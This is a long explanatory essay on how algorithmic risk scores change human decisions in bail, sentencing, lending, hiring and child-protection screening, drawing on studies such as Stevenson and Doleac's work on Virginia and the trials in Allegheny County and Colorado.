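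A court that wants to limit overrides to the judges who are good at them can't rely on judges to know whether they are. In Green and Chen's experiment, about 24 percent of the participants who saw the model's forecasts did better than the model. But participants who were more confident tended to do worse, and they couldn't tell whether the model had been accurate on the cases they saw. Judges may know their own abilities better than online volunteers do, but a record of how their past overrides turned out would be a safer guide than their confidence.

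### When leaving out race leaves a stereotype in place

Evidence from Miami and Philadelphia suggests that some bail judges hold false beliefs about a group, and such a belief may lead a judge to override a score. A race-blind score can't correct the belief, because it doesn't show how the groups differ. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2023) shows mathematically that hiding a group trait from the machine can therefore leave a larger gap between groups in the final decisions.

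Suppose that, among people with a certain file, 28 percent of group A and 32 percent of group B would miss court. The groups are the same size. A judge wrongly believes the figures are 20 and 40 percent, a gap of 20 points instead of 4.

A blind score gives everyone with this file a risk of 30 percent. That matches the average the judge already had in mind, so the judge learns nothing and still estimates 20 and 40. A score that uses group membership gives 28 and 32. The judge then combines these figures with the old belief:

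gap in the judge's estimates = w × true gap + (1 − w) × believed gap

Here w is the weight the judge gives to the score. The weight is larger when the score is based on more cases and the judge was less certain before seeing it. If w is 0.75, the judge's estimates become 26 and 34.

| Who makes the estimate | Gap with a blind score | Gap with a group-aware score |
|---|---|---|
| The score alone | 0 points | 4 points |
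| The judge, using the score | 20 points | 8 points |

Of the two scores, the blind one leads to a smaller gap if a machine decides, but a larger gap if this judge does.

Gillis and colleagues tested the idea with gender instead of race. Participants saw a person's age, gender and education, along with the average maths test score of similar people, and estimated how well that person had done on the test. When the average pooled men and women, participants estimated that men had done better overall, although women had. When the average was calculated separately for each gender, the gap between participants' estimates for men and women was indistinguishable from zero.

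The researchers call these results preliminary. The results arose because participants misunderstood how age and education related to each gender's scores. Participants did not seem to apply a simple stereotype by marking women down compared with men of the same age and education.

In bail, a race-aware score would face the legal objection to disparate treatment. It would also need to be trained on a label that policing has not skewed. Otherwise, a judge who trusted the score might form more exaggerated beliefs about racial groups than before.

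## What happened when scores were brought into sentencing

A bail judge mainly forecasts what a defendant will do before trial. A sentencing judge also decides how much blame the person deserves, whether the sentence will deter others, and whether anything about the person calls for mercy, so a correct forecast doesn't determine the sentence by itself.

These aims conflict when the defendant is young. Young people reoffend more often, so nearly every risk tool gives them higher scores. But courts have long been lenient with them, because they are more impulsive, more easily led by friends and likely to grow out of crime. A checklist that Virginia used at sentencing gave 13 points for being under 30 and only 9 for having served five or more terms in jail or prison. On those two factors alone, a 21-year-old with no record scored higher than a 50-year-old who had served five terms. Megan Stevenson,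 who studied Kentucky's bail law, said people are labeled high risk "largely because they're 19 years old," the Equal Justice Initiative reports.

*Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Post-Conviction Placements* (Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, 2019) describes a model in which the offender's blame sets a range of acceptable sentences and risk moves the sentence up or down within it. If a theft deserves 6 to 18 months, a low-risk thief might get 6 months and a high-risk thief 18, but even certainty about another theft could not justify five years. Slobogin (2021) proposes a sentencing system of this kind. According to *Assessing Risk* (2019), the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law, has endorsed considering risk at sentencing since 2017, particularly to give lower-risk people lighter or alternative sentences. Wisconsin is stricter, since the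 Loomis ruling bars its judges from using COMPAS scores to decide how severe a sentence should be.

Omitted payoff bias is also a bigger problem in sentencing than in bail, because sentencing has several aims. A judge who gives a high-risk teenager probation may have predicted the risk correctly and chosen to be merciful anyway.

### Virginia's checklist

The most detailed evidence comes from Virginia, where Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied what happened after courts began using risk scores (*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, 2019). The state abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, it aimed to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. To choose them, the state's sentencing commission used 1,500 past cases to build a checklist that predicted whether someone would be convicted of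 a new felony within three years of returning to the community.

The checklist covered the type of offence, criminal record, age, gender, employment and marital status, but not race. Courts across the state began using it in July 2002 for people who met three main conditions:

- They had a felony conviction for a drug offence, theft or fraud.
- They had no current or earlier conviction for a violent crime.
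- The state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison for them.

The judge received a cover sheet showing the recommended range of sentences. If the person scored below a cut-off, the sheet also had a tick in a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment." The alternative was probation or a similar penalty, or a shorter jail term for someone facing prison. Judges could ignore the recommendation. Most cases ended in guilty pleas, often after a deal, so prosecutors also influenced how much the score mattered.

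Stevenson and Doleac first compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it, who were alike except for the recommendation. They then compared the change in sentences for eligible people with the change for everyone else. If, for example, incarceration fell from 80 to 75 percent among eligible people and from 70 to 68 percent among the rest, they would attribute a fall of 3 percentage points to the checklist. Finally, they checked whether that effect differed by age or race.

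### Different people behind bars, but no fewer of them

The tick affected sentencing. People just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Still, judges followed the recommendation in only 44 percent of the cases that had one.

Yet the checklist did not change the overall share of people incarcerated or the average sentence. Judges seem to have treated a missing tick as a sign of higher risk. Sentences fell by about 7 percent for the fifth of people with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest.

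If the scores had helped judges tell risky people from safe ones, this reshuffling should have reduced crime. The working paper instead found that new felony convictions rose by about one percentage point. The *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) to the published version puts the rise at 0.8 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. The published article, also titled *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), reports no detectable gain in public safety.

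The comparison at the cut-off is evidence against one possible reason, that jail made high-risk people more likely to offend after release. People just above the cut-off were incarcerated more often than people just below it, but they were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 points less likely within seven.

A second possible reason is that the checklist predicted poorly. Its AUC was 0.579, not far above the 0.5 of a coin toss. A machine learning model that Stevenson and Doleac built with many more facts reached only 0.591, so a more sophisticated formula would have helped little. Everyone the checklist scored had committed fairly similar offences, which makes people harder to rank.

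Judges also used the checklist less over time. The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. In a survey, 38 percent of Virginia judges said they relied mainly on experience.

Under Virginia's separate tool for sex offences, a high score extended the top of the recommended range by 50, 100 or 300 percent, but a low score didn't reduce the recommendation. Yet sentences for rape fell by about 24 percent after the tool was introduced. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they could cite a low score in their defence if a person they had treated leniently committed another crime. This resembles Albright's explanation for Kentucky, where a recommendation seemed to protect judges from blame. It can't be the whole explanation, because sentences for sexual assault rose sharply, as Stevenson and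 Doleac report in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing*.

### What full compliance would have done to the young

After Virginia adopted the nonviolent checklist, people under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older people, and their sentences grew about 12 percent longer. The effect would have been larger if judges had not been more lenient with young people. Among people with the same score and the same recommended sentence, judges were 6 or 7 percentage points more likely to spare those under 23 from jail or prison.

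Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. The table shows changes in the chance of incarceration, in percentage points. The simulated figures come from the published version's appendix.

| | All eligible people | Under 23, relative to older people | Black people, relative to white people |
|---|---|---|---|
| What judges did | No clear change | +4 | No clear change |
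| Simulation: everyone with a tick avoids jail and prison | −19 | +12 | +3 (could be chance) |
| Simulation: the same, except that people facing prison get 12 months in jail | −7 | +8 | 0 |

Full compliance would have kept many people out of jail, as the legislature wanted, but young people would have benefited much less than older people. The working paper's main simulation also gave identical sentences to people with the same score and recommended range. In that simulation, young people's chance of incarceration rose by 15 points relative to older people's, and their relative sentence length rose by about half. As of June 2026, the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* ruled out automatic compliance by requiring a judicial officer to make every sentencing decision.

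Stevenson and Doleac think judges spared young people on purpose. If judges had departed from the checklist because they knew more about risk, a second risk model might have explained their departures, but it didn't. That model used only recorded facts, so it couldn't test whether judges noticed something useful in court. Still, judges have long been openly lenient towards the young, so deliberate mercy is more plausible than a widespread error about who reoffends.

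Stevenson and Doleac expect bail judges to be as reluctant as sentencing judges to jail teenagers, even though bail law gives them fewer reasons to be lenient. If they are right, simulations such as the one in New York have counted some leniency as poor prediction, and so overstated how much an algorithm could improve on judges.

### Why the racial gap barely moved statewide

In Virginia, Black defendants had higher risk scores on average. Among people with the same recommended sentence, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be recommended for an alternative to jail or prison. The inputs that contributed most to the racial gap in scores were earlier incarceration, employment, gender and marital status. A revised checklist later dropped employment and marital status, which are not part of the crime. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that racial disparities in sentencing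 changed after the revision.

They also found no evidence that the original checklist had widened the statewide gap in sentence length between Black and white defendants. But the estimate is imprecise, and they could not rule out a 12 percent increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'.

Their explanation is that the effect of scores on disparities depends on how judges sentenced without them. Suppose judges without a score already spare 41 percent of white defendants and 30 percent of Black defendants from jail. If a tool recommends sparing the same shares, its recommendations have an 11-point racial gap, but following them would not change the gap in sentences. Virginia's judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly, so the scores encouraged what they were already doing. With young people, the scores encouraged judges to depart from their usual sentencing.

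The result was different among the judges who used the checklist most. Stevenson and Doleac looked at the half of judges whose sentences jumped most at the cut-off. For these judges, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points and their sentence length by about 17 percent, both relative to white defendants. The first figure could plausibly be due to chance, but the second is less likely to be. One cause was that Black defendants had higher scores. Another was that judges more often showed leniency to high-scoring white defendants than to high-scoring Black defendants.

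Stevenson and Doleac call this a "red flag" but don't assume it would happen everywhere. Judges who respond strongly to a score may also differ from their colleagues in other ways.

Even with the checklist in use, Black defendants received sentences about 12 percent longer than those of white defendants with the same score and recommended sentence before the same judge, according to Stevenson and Doleac's appendix. This risk-adjusted disparity hardly changed when they added their own risk model, which included race, so it doesn't seem to arise because the checklist understated Black defendants' risk. The checklist did not remove the disparity, though it may not have caused it.

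### Low-risk people whom judges jailed anyway

Yi-Jen Ho, a management scientist, led another study of Virginia, covering more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* summarises the results. It calls the tool AI, although the tool Stevenson and Doleac studied for these offences was a points checklist.

Ho found that a recommendation for alternative punishment raised low-risk people's chance of avoiding incarceration by 16 percent for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. Jail terms were nearly a month shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac found no overall change, which is compatible with Ho's result because they also counted people who got no recommendation and received harsher sentences.

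When the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration, about 14 percent of people reoffended if the judge agreed, compared with 25.71 percent if the judge chose incarceration. Ho concluded that following the recommendations reduces both incarceration and reoffending.

However, judges chose who went into each group, and that choice alone could produce the difference. Suppose the tool recommends alternatives to jail for 200 people. Half have a stable home and half have an untreated addiction, which the score doesn't count. Whatever sentence they get, 14 of the first hundred and 26 of the second hundred will reoffend. A judge who learns about the addictions in court diverts the first hundred and jails the second. The reoffending rate is then 14 percent for those diverted and 26 percent for those jailed, even though the sentences had no effect. In that case, the figures would be evidence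 that judges had spotted risks the tool missed.

The comparison at the cut-off is less prone to this problem because people on either side of it were similar. In that comparison, the people more likely to be incarcerated had fewer new charges, partly because they spent longer in custody.

Ho also reported that judges more often refused the recommended alternative when the low-risk person was Black. Similar Black offenders were 6 percent less likely to receive an alternative, and their jail terms were a month longer. Judges had been treating women more leniently than men, but the recommendations narrowed that gap.

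Stevenson and Doleac, by contrast, found that among people with a tick, which marked them as low-risk, judges spared Black and white defendants from incarceration at rates that did not differ significantly. Among people without a tick, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants than white ones. Stevenson and Doleac examined only the first two years of statewide use, so a smaller sample may explain why they found no significant difference among low-risk people.

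Local differences could account for some of the gap, as in Kentucky. Stevenson and Doleac cite research suggesting that Virginia judges divert more low-risk people when their county offers an alternative such as mental health treatment. But in Stevenson and Doleac's own data, the racial gap in sentence length shrinks only from about 15 to 12 percent when they compare people before the same judge.

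### The same score for a rich and a poor defendant

An experiment can remove the selection problem by giving different judges the same case. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges’ Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020), 340 judges with criminal sentencing experience decided how to sentence a defendant in a written case. The researchers varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent and whether the judge saw risk information. The table shows the chance that a judge would choose incarceration.

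| | Without risk information | With risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% |
| Poor defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% |

The same information helped the affluent defendant and hurt the poor one. The gap between them stayed about the same size but changed direction. Without the information, judges were harsher on the affluent defendant by 14 points, and with it they were harsher on the poor defendant by 17 points. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for the judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction.

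Like youth, poverty may make a theft seem more forgivable to a judge thinking about blame. But if a risk score shifts the judge's attention to danger, poverty may instead look like a reason to expect more crime. The percentages fit this explanation but don't prove it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the score may have triggered negative stereotypes about poor people.

Judges in Virginia's courts, by contrast, gave unemployed people sentences about 7 percent shorter than those of other people with the same score and recommended sentence. The Virginia score already included points for unemployment, so judges may have been undoing part of their effect. The experiment also used written cases, which leave out much of what happens at a real hearing, and it varied wealth, not race.

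### The tool that Pennsylvania's judges ignored

Pennsylvania's legislature ordered a sentencing tool in 2010, and courts received it about ten years later, early in the pandemic. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 criminal judges and other court officials and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool and that some didn't know it existed.

Before the tool launched, activists, lawyers and academics who opposed it persuaded the state's sentencing commission not to show judges the risk scores. Instead, the tool suggests that the judge get "additional information" about people at low or high risk, usually a report on their background. The commission hoped these reports would lead judges to choose alternatives to prison more often.

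Judges told Pruss that the reports added little. In some counties, including those containing Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, a judge could learn the same information by talking to the defendant. In other counties, the reports already contained a different risk score. A report can also take 60 days, and one judge refused to leave a person in jail that long "because some computer program said so."

Many judges worried about racial bias, but Pruss considers this a secondary reason for not using the risk score. Even judges who liked risk scores did not find this one useful. Most of the judges she interviewed wanted more data, such as which programmes work for people with drug problems.

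Interviews with 23 people can't measure the tool's effect on sentences, but the commission's own early analysis also found no impact. Some activists saw it as a victory that the tool was harmless. Pruss disagrees, because the state spent years and public money on a tool that only appeared to address mass incarceration and racial disparities.

### What the systematic reviews found

Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 studies of more than 1.4 million people that compared decisions made with and without a risk tool. The decisions concerned detention before trial, sentencing and release from custody, for adults and adolescents. With a tool, the odds of confinement were 0.63 times as high. A court that confined 50 percent of people without a tool would therefore confine about 39 percent with one. The odds of reoffending were 0.85 times as high with a tool. But neither result remained statistically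 significant after the researchers removed studies with a high risk of bias.

Only six of the studies examined race or ethnicity. Five of these found that fewer people from minority groups were confined after courts adopted a tool, but only two found that the disparity shrank. In the others, confinement of white people may have fallen just as much. Viljoen and colleagues concluded that the effect on racial disparities was unclear.

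In *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments*, Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent (2024) reviewed 21 articles covering 13 tools. Ten articles found that a tool neither created nor worsened racial or ethnic disparities, eight found that it reduced them, and three found that it had a disparate impact. Only one of those three received a strong rating for quality. Lawson and colleagues concluded that there is no strong evidence that the tools increase disparities, and some sign that they can reduce disparities.

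The count offers only limited reassurance. A study can easily miss a real change. Virginia's statewide estimate, for example, could have missed a 12 percent increase in relative sentence length. Few of the articles compared disparities before and after a tool was introduced, the design Lawson and colleagues consider best. Most examined pretrial decisions, where judges have less reason to weigh blame against risk than they do at sentencing.

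In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still rely mainly on Virginia for evidence about how scores change judges' sentences. They note that high-quality studies cover only a few tools, nearly all of them American. They also take the declining influence of Virginia's checklist as evidence against the fear that judges will start following scores automatically.

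## Lending, hiring and child protection

Banks, employers and child protection agencies also base decisions on predictions about what people will do or what will happen to them. Results from criminal courts may not apply in these fields, which differ in the data a model can learn from, how freely people can depart from its recommendation, and whether anyone finds out how rejected cases turned out.

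| | Lending | Hiring | Child protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual label | Missed loan payments | Job offers or managers' ratings | Removal of a child to foster care |
| Who produces that outcome | Mainly the borrower | The employer | The agency and a court |
| Room to depart from the score | Little at online lenders, more where a loan officer sets terms | A lot, because people still hold the interviews | A lot, although some agencies set a default for high scores |
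| What happens to rejected cases | The lender doesn't see whether they would have repaid | The employer doesn't see how they would have worked | The child may turn up later in agency or hospital records |

A missed payment is a better label than an arrest, because lenders record it for every borrower and it doesn't depend on where police patrol, though a lender can make default more likely by charging a higher rate. In hiring and child protection, the label is usually a later decision by the same organisation, so a model may learn the organisation's habits along with real differences between people.

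### Loan officers and online lenders

A lender may charge riskier borrowers more, so a gap in interest rates between Black and white borrowers doesn't prove discrimination. To test for it, researchers need to compare borrowers who pose the same risk to the lender. Robert Bartlett, a law professor, and three finance researchers found many such borrowers among Americans with mortgages backed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac.

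These two companies cover the loss if a borrower defaults, and they charge the lender a fee based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Two borrowers in the same cell of the fee table therefore cost the lender the same in credit risk, so the lender can't cite the chance of default to justify charging one of them a higher interest rate.

In their 2019 working paper, Bartlett and his colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more in interest than comparable borrowers when buying a house and 0.036 points more when refinancing. On a $300,000 loan, the gap for buying a house is about $237 a year. Online lenders, whose customers fill in a form instead of meeting a loan officer, also charged minority borrowers more, but the gap was about 40 percent smaller. Bartlett and his colleagues also found that discrimination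 led lenders to reject many minority applicants, but found no such discrimination in approvals by online lenders.

The version published in 2022 is less encouraging about algorithms. On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gaps in interest rates were similar at online and other lenders. Online lenders had smaller gaps only on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

Lenders can overcharge minority borrowers without meeting them if they use a program to maximise profit. Bartlett and his colleagues suggested that both face-to-face and algorithmic lenders charge more where they face little competition, or to people who seem unlikely to shop around. A model that predicts who will accept a high rate could select Black and Hispanic borrowers more often. A more accurate forecast of default wouldn't fix this, because the lender would be using a different forecast to set the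 price.

The comparison also separates human from algorithmic decisions less clearly than one between a judge and a formula. Conventional lenders use credit scores and automated checks too, so the comparison mostly measures what a loan officer adds to a process that is already partly statistical.

### Who gains from a better credit model

Lenders have used credit scores for decades, so for many of them the practical choice is between an older formula and a newer one. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), the economist Andreas Fuster and his colleagues predicted default on American mortgages with both traditional statistical models and machine learning. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from switching to machine learning.

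A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. An older model assigns 100 white and 100 Black borrowers the same 11 percent risk of default. A more flexible model puts half of the 200 at 6 percent and the other half at 16 percent. If 60 of the white borrowers and 40 of the Black borrowers are in the safer half, then 60 percent of white borrowers and 40 percent of Black borrowers can now get a cheaper loan, while everyone else pays more.

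The new model could have this effect because it infers borrowers' race from other facts, or because it captures more complicated links between those facts and default. Fuster and his colleagues attribute most of the change to the second cause, so deleting proxies for race would do little to undo it. Their study compares two models with each other and therefore can't show whether either is fairer than a loan officer.

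### Thin credit files

Both formulas depend on what is in the applicant's credit file. Someone who has had several loans and credit cards has a thick file, with years of payments for a model to learn from. Someone who has had one card for a year has a thin file, and a lender can't tell much from it.

As with defendants' files, a good credit file helps an applicant less when it is less reliable. If applicants default 20 percent of the time on average and two files indicate a risk of 5 percent, the lender's estimate is 8 percent for a file that is 80 percent reliable and 14 percent for one that is 40 percent reliable. A lender that accepts only applicants with an estimated risk below 10 percent accepts the applicant with the more reliable file and rejects the other.

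The economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) that widely used credit scores are noisier forecasts of default for groups that lenders have historically underserved. Most of the noise came from the contents of the credit files rather than the scoring formula, so letting the formula use race would not have helped much. They estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half of the disparity in mortgage approvals.

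A loan officer reading the same thin file would face the same uncertainty. The officer could ask for rent receipts or bank statements, but a lender could also feed those to a model, so the remedy is better data whether a person or a model decides.

People with little credit history also tend to have trouble building one. A bank that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid, and the applicant doesn't get the loan that would have built up a record. The bank could lose money by lending to a few such people, but it would also get the missing information. Researchers have tested this idea on job applicants.

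### Interviewing people the model knows little about

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. Its recruiters rejected about 95 percent of applicants from their résumés alone. The researchers built models to choose whom to interview and trained them on whether interviewed applicants received and accepted a job offer.

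The usual approach is supervised learning, in which a model learns from past cases and picks the applicants with the highest predicted success. It favours kinds of people the company has often hired. Li and colleagues compared it with a model that adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted success + bonus for how little the model knows about similar applicants

In a hypothetical company, recruiters have interviewed 400 people from familiar universities and hired 80, or 20 percent. They have interviewed only 25 people from unfamiliar universities and hired 4, or 16 percent. A supervised model always picks candidates from familiar universities because their rate is higher. An exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty, which is far greater for the unfamiliar universities. If the bonus is one standard error, a common measure of how far an estimate might be off, it adds 2 points to the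 score for familiar universities and 7 to the score for unfamiliar ones. The totals are 22 and 23, so the exploring model picks someone from an unfamiliar university to interview.

If the company hires 25 of the first 100 people it interviews from unfamiliar universities, the model will keep choosing such applicants on merit. If it hires only 10, their score falls to 13 and the model goes back to choosing applicants from familiar universities. The supervised model would never have collected these results.

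At the real company, the two models used the same data and the same label, and both chose people who were more likely to be hired than those the recruiters had chosen. But the supervised model selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, while the exploring model selected a more diverse group than the recruiters did.

These results come from simulations on past applications, so Li and colleagues had to estimate how applicants whom screeners rejected would have done in an interview. As in the bail studies, they used the differences in leniency between screeners. The label is also a weakness because the company's own interviewers decide who gets an offer. If they are prejudiced, a model that explores will learn their prejudices more thoroughly than before.

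### Copying recruiters and learning from their inconsistency

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the standard warning about models that learn from past hiring. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's," as in the name of a women's chess club. *In AI-Powered Recruiting, Algorithm Design Matters* describes the tool as systematically selecting men over women. Amazon's engineers removed the terms they had noticed but couldn't be sure the model wouldn't penalize others, and the company dropped the project.

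The case shows that a model can learn a preference from past decisions, but a model that copied Amazon's recruiters perfectly would have been exactly as biased as they were. Nobody published how the recruiters would have ranked the same women, so the case doesn't show that the model was worse.

A model can do better than the people it learns from if it is trained to predict how candidates performed rather than whether recruiters liked their résumés. The economist Bo Cowgill tested this in a field experiment on hiring for white-collar jobs. Applicants the model rated highly were randomly assigned to either an automatic interview or the usual human screening. The model's candidates were 14 percent more likely to pass their interviews and receive an offer. The model's advantage was greatest among unconventional candidates, such as people without a personal referral.

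Cowgill's explanation is that recruiters are inconsistent. If they always rejected applicants without a referral, the data would contain no successful ones, and a model would copy the bias. Because recruiters sometimes accepted such applicants, the model could learn from those who did well. Inconsistency makes human decisions unfair to individuals, but it can also provide the evidence a model needs to correct a bias. Li and colleagues produce such evidence deliberately, which seems preferable to relying on recruiters' inconsistency.

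### Screening reports of child neglect in Allegheny County

When someone reports that a child may be in danger, an American child protection agency has to decide whether to investigate. Missing a real case can lead to a child's death, while an unnecessary investigation can frighten a family. Human decisions about whether to investigate also show discrimination. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites research from Michigan in which calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for up to 19 percent of that gap.

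Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has the most closely studied child protection tool. Before August 2016, hotline workers relied on their own judgement. They could look up a family's history in the county's records, but had little guidance on how to use it, and they did not learn what happened to most families they decided not to investigate. About 13 percent of the county's residents are Black, but half of the reports involve a Black child, so much of the disparity arises before workers make any decision.

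The Allegheny Family Screening Tool now gives each report a score from 1 to 20. It draws on records from child protection, the courts, jails and other county services, and doesn't use race. State law requires the county to investigate any report that meets the legal definition of abuse, so the score affects only the other reports, which are mostly about neglect. If the score is above 17 and the report involves a child aged 16 or under, the default is to investigate, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to.

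The first version predicted whether someone would report the child again if the county didn't investigate, and whether the child would go into foster care if it did. The county's Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that later versions stopped predicting repeat reports because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. For example, a neighbour with a grudge can make a second report.

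Foster care placement is a more serious event, but officials decide when it happens, and they may be biased. Placement may also track poverty. StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* describes a United Nations report which found that more than 75 percent of American children taken into foster care are removed because of alleged neglect, which often means unstable housing or a lack of food. A model that predicts removal accurately would then give high scores to families who mainly need money.

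### The score alone, and workers with and without it

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. The county then sent the researchers better data. The table uses the corrected figures from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), which cover only reports where workers had a choice.

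| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Decisions based on the score alone would have had a gap more than twice as large as the gap in workers' decisions, whether or not they had the score. Workers who had the score did only slightly better than workers did before it was introduced.

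The comparison with the hypothetical rule is not quite fair, because the rule would have investigated 58 percent of all the children, more than the workers did. The county's own flag for mandatory investigation was stricter. In the same data, it covered only 26 percent of children, fewer than the workers investigated. Yet it covered 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children, a gap of 11.7 points, which is still larger than the workers' gap.

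Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, since the county never meant to base decisions on the score alone. But Cheng and colleagues had a reason to make it, because critics worry that a county short of money might one day automate the decision. All these gaps are also unadjusted for differences in the danger children face. If Black children in the county face more danger, perhaps because their families are poorer, part of each gap could be justified, but we can't tell how much from the foster care label.

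Workers disagreed with the score about a third of the time, according to an Associated Press investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center. Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed 13 workers and supervisors, who said they weighed everything they knew about a family and adjusted for what they thought the tool got wrong.

For part of the tool's first years, a technical fault gave workers wrong scores for some families, which made it possible to test whether such departures are sensible. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. The researchers also found no sign that workers responded to the tool's recommendations differently by race in a way that would add to existing disparities, the opposite of what Albright found among Kentucky's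 judges.

It is harder to say whether the score alone or workers using the tool predict better. In the original data, the score was right for 51.0 percent of children and the workers for 46.5 percent. In the corrected data, the score was right for 48.4 percent and the workers for 50.4 percent. This measure of accuracy is unreliable, because an investigation can change the outcome used to judge the prediction. A child whom nobody investigates is unlikely to enter foster care soon, however great the danger. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

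### How a default narrowed the gap

Rittenhouse and colleagues used 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 to study what changed when Allegheny County introduced the tool. Before the tool, workers investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving only white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and fell by 3.1 points.

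This is a bigger improvement than in the table above, where the gap fell by less than a point. One study counts children and starts in 2015, while the other counts reports, starts five years earlier and runs more than a year longer. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that the overall gap fell sharply in the year the tool arrived and then widened again.

The improvement lasted among reports with the highest scores, where the default to investigate usually applies. There the gap fell by 6.0 points out of 9.2. Although Black families' scores trigger the default more often, it can narrow the gap if workers had been investigating white families less often than Black families with equally high scores. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white families have scores above the cut-off, and workers investigate 60 of the Black families but only 50 of the white ones. If a default that workers rarely override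 raised these figures to 70 and 66, the gap would shrink from 10 points to 4.

So the county reduced this gap partly by investigating more people. Whether that is good depends on whether the investigations found children in danger. Cases in which workers did not investigate a family and its child went into foster care within six months fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of reports about white families, and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent of reports about Black families. Investigations that led to no removal became slightly rarer overall but more common among the highest-scoring cases.

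Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimated an outcome-adjusted disparity, which compares Black and white children who would have been equally likely to enter foster care if left at home. This disparity fell from roughly 9 or 10 percentage points to 6 or 7. The gap in how often children entered foster care within three months fell by about half, or 1.7 points, although that estimate is only marginally statistically significant.

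Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county. An earlier outside evaluation that the county commissioned also found that the tool narrowed the gap in investigations, but it suggested that accuracy improved mainly for white children. Unlike a randomized trial, a before-and-after study also can't rule out that something else changed at the same time.

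### A randomized trial with hospital records

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial in a large Colorado county that covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers there meet each weekday morning and choose about 30 percent of reports to investigate. The teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted removal to foster care within two years for a random set of households, but not for the rest.

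The researchers linked the children to hospital records from across the state. These records measure harm in a way that doesn't depend on the agency's decisions, which avoids much of the problem with using foster care as a label. They also cover children the agency did not investigate, whereas banks and employers have no such records for the people they reject.

Children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. These teams chose different children to investigate, but they didn't investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. Later harm was lower among the families they turned away than among those turned away by teams without the score, which means the teams with the score were better at recognising who was safe.

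A score can, surprisingly, help people who don't follow it, and Grimon and Mills found a possible reason in the teams' discussion notes. The score summarises in one number a family's history, which workers otherwise have to look up piece by piece, and it doesn't include the new allegation. With that summary, teams seem to have paid more attention to the allegation itself and to recent changes in the family. In the terms of the bail example, the score supplied f(X), so the workers could look for U.

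The results on race are promising, but only about 170 of the children in the trial were Black. Without the score, workers were nearly twice as likely to investigate Black children as other children at the same level of predicted risk. With the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. In one version of the paper, the original gap among low-scoring children is 60 percentage points, but some of the groups used to calculate it may have had as few as 23 children.

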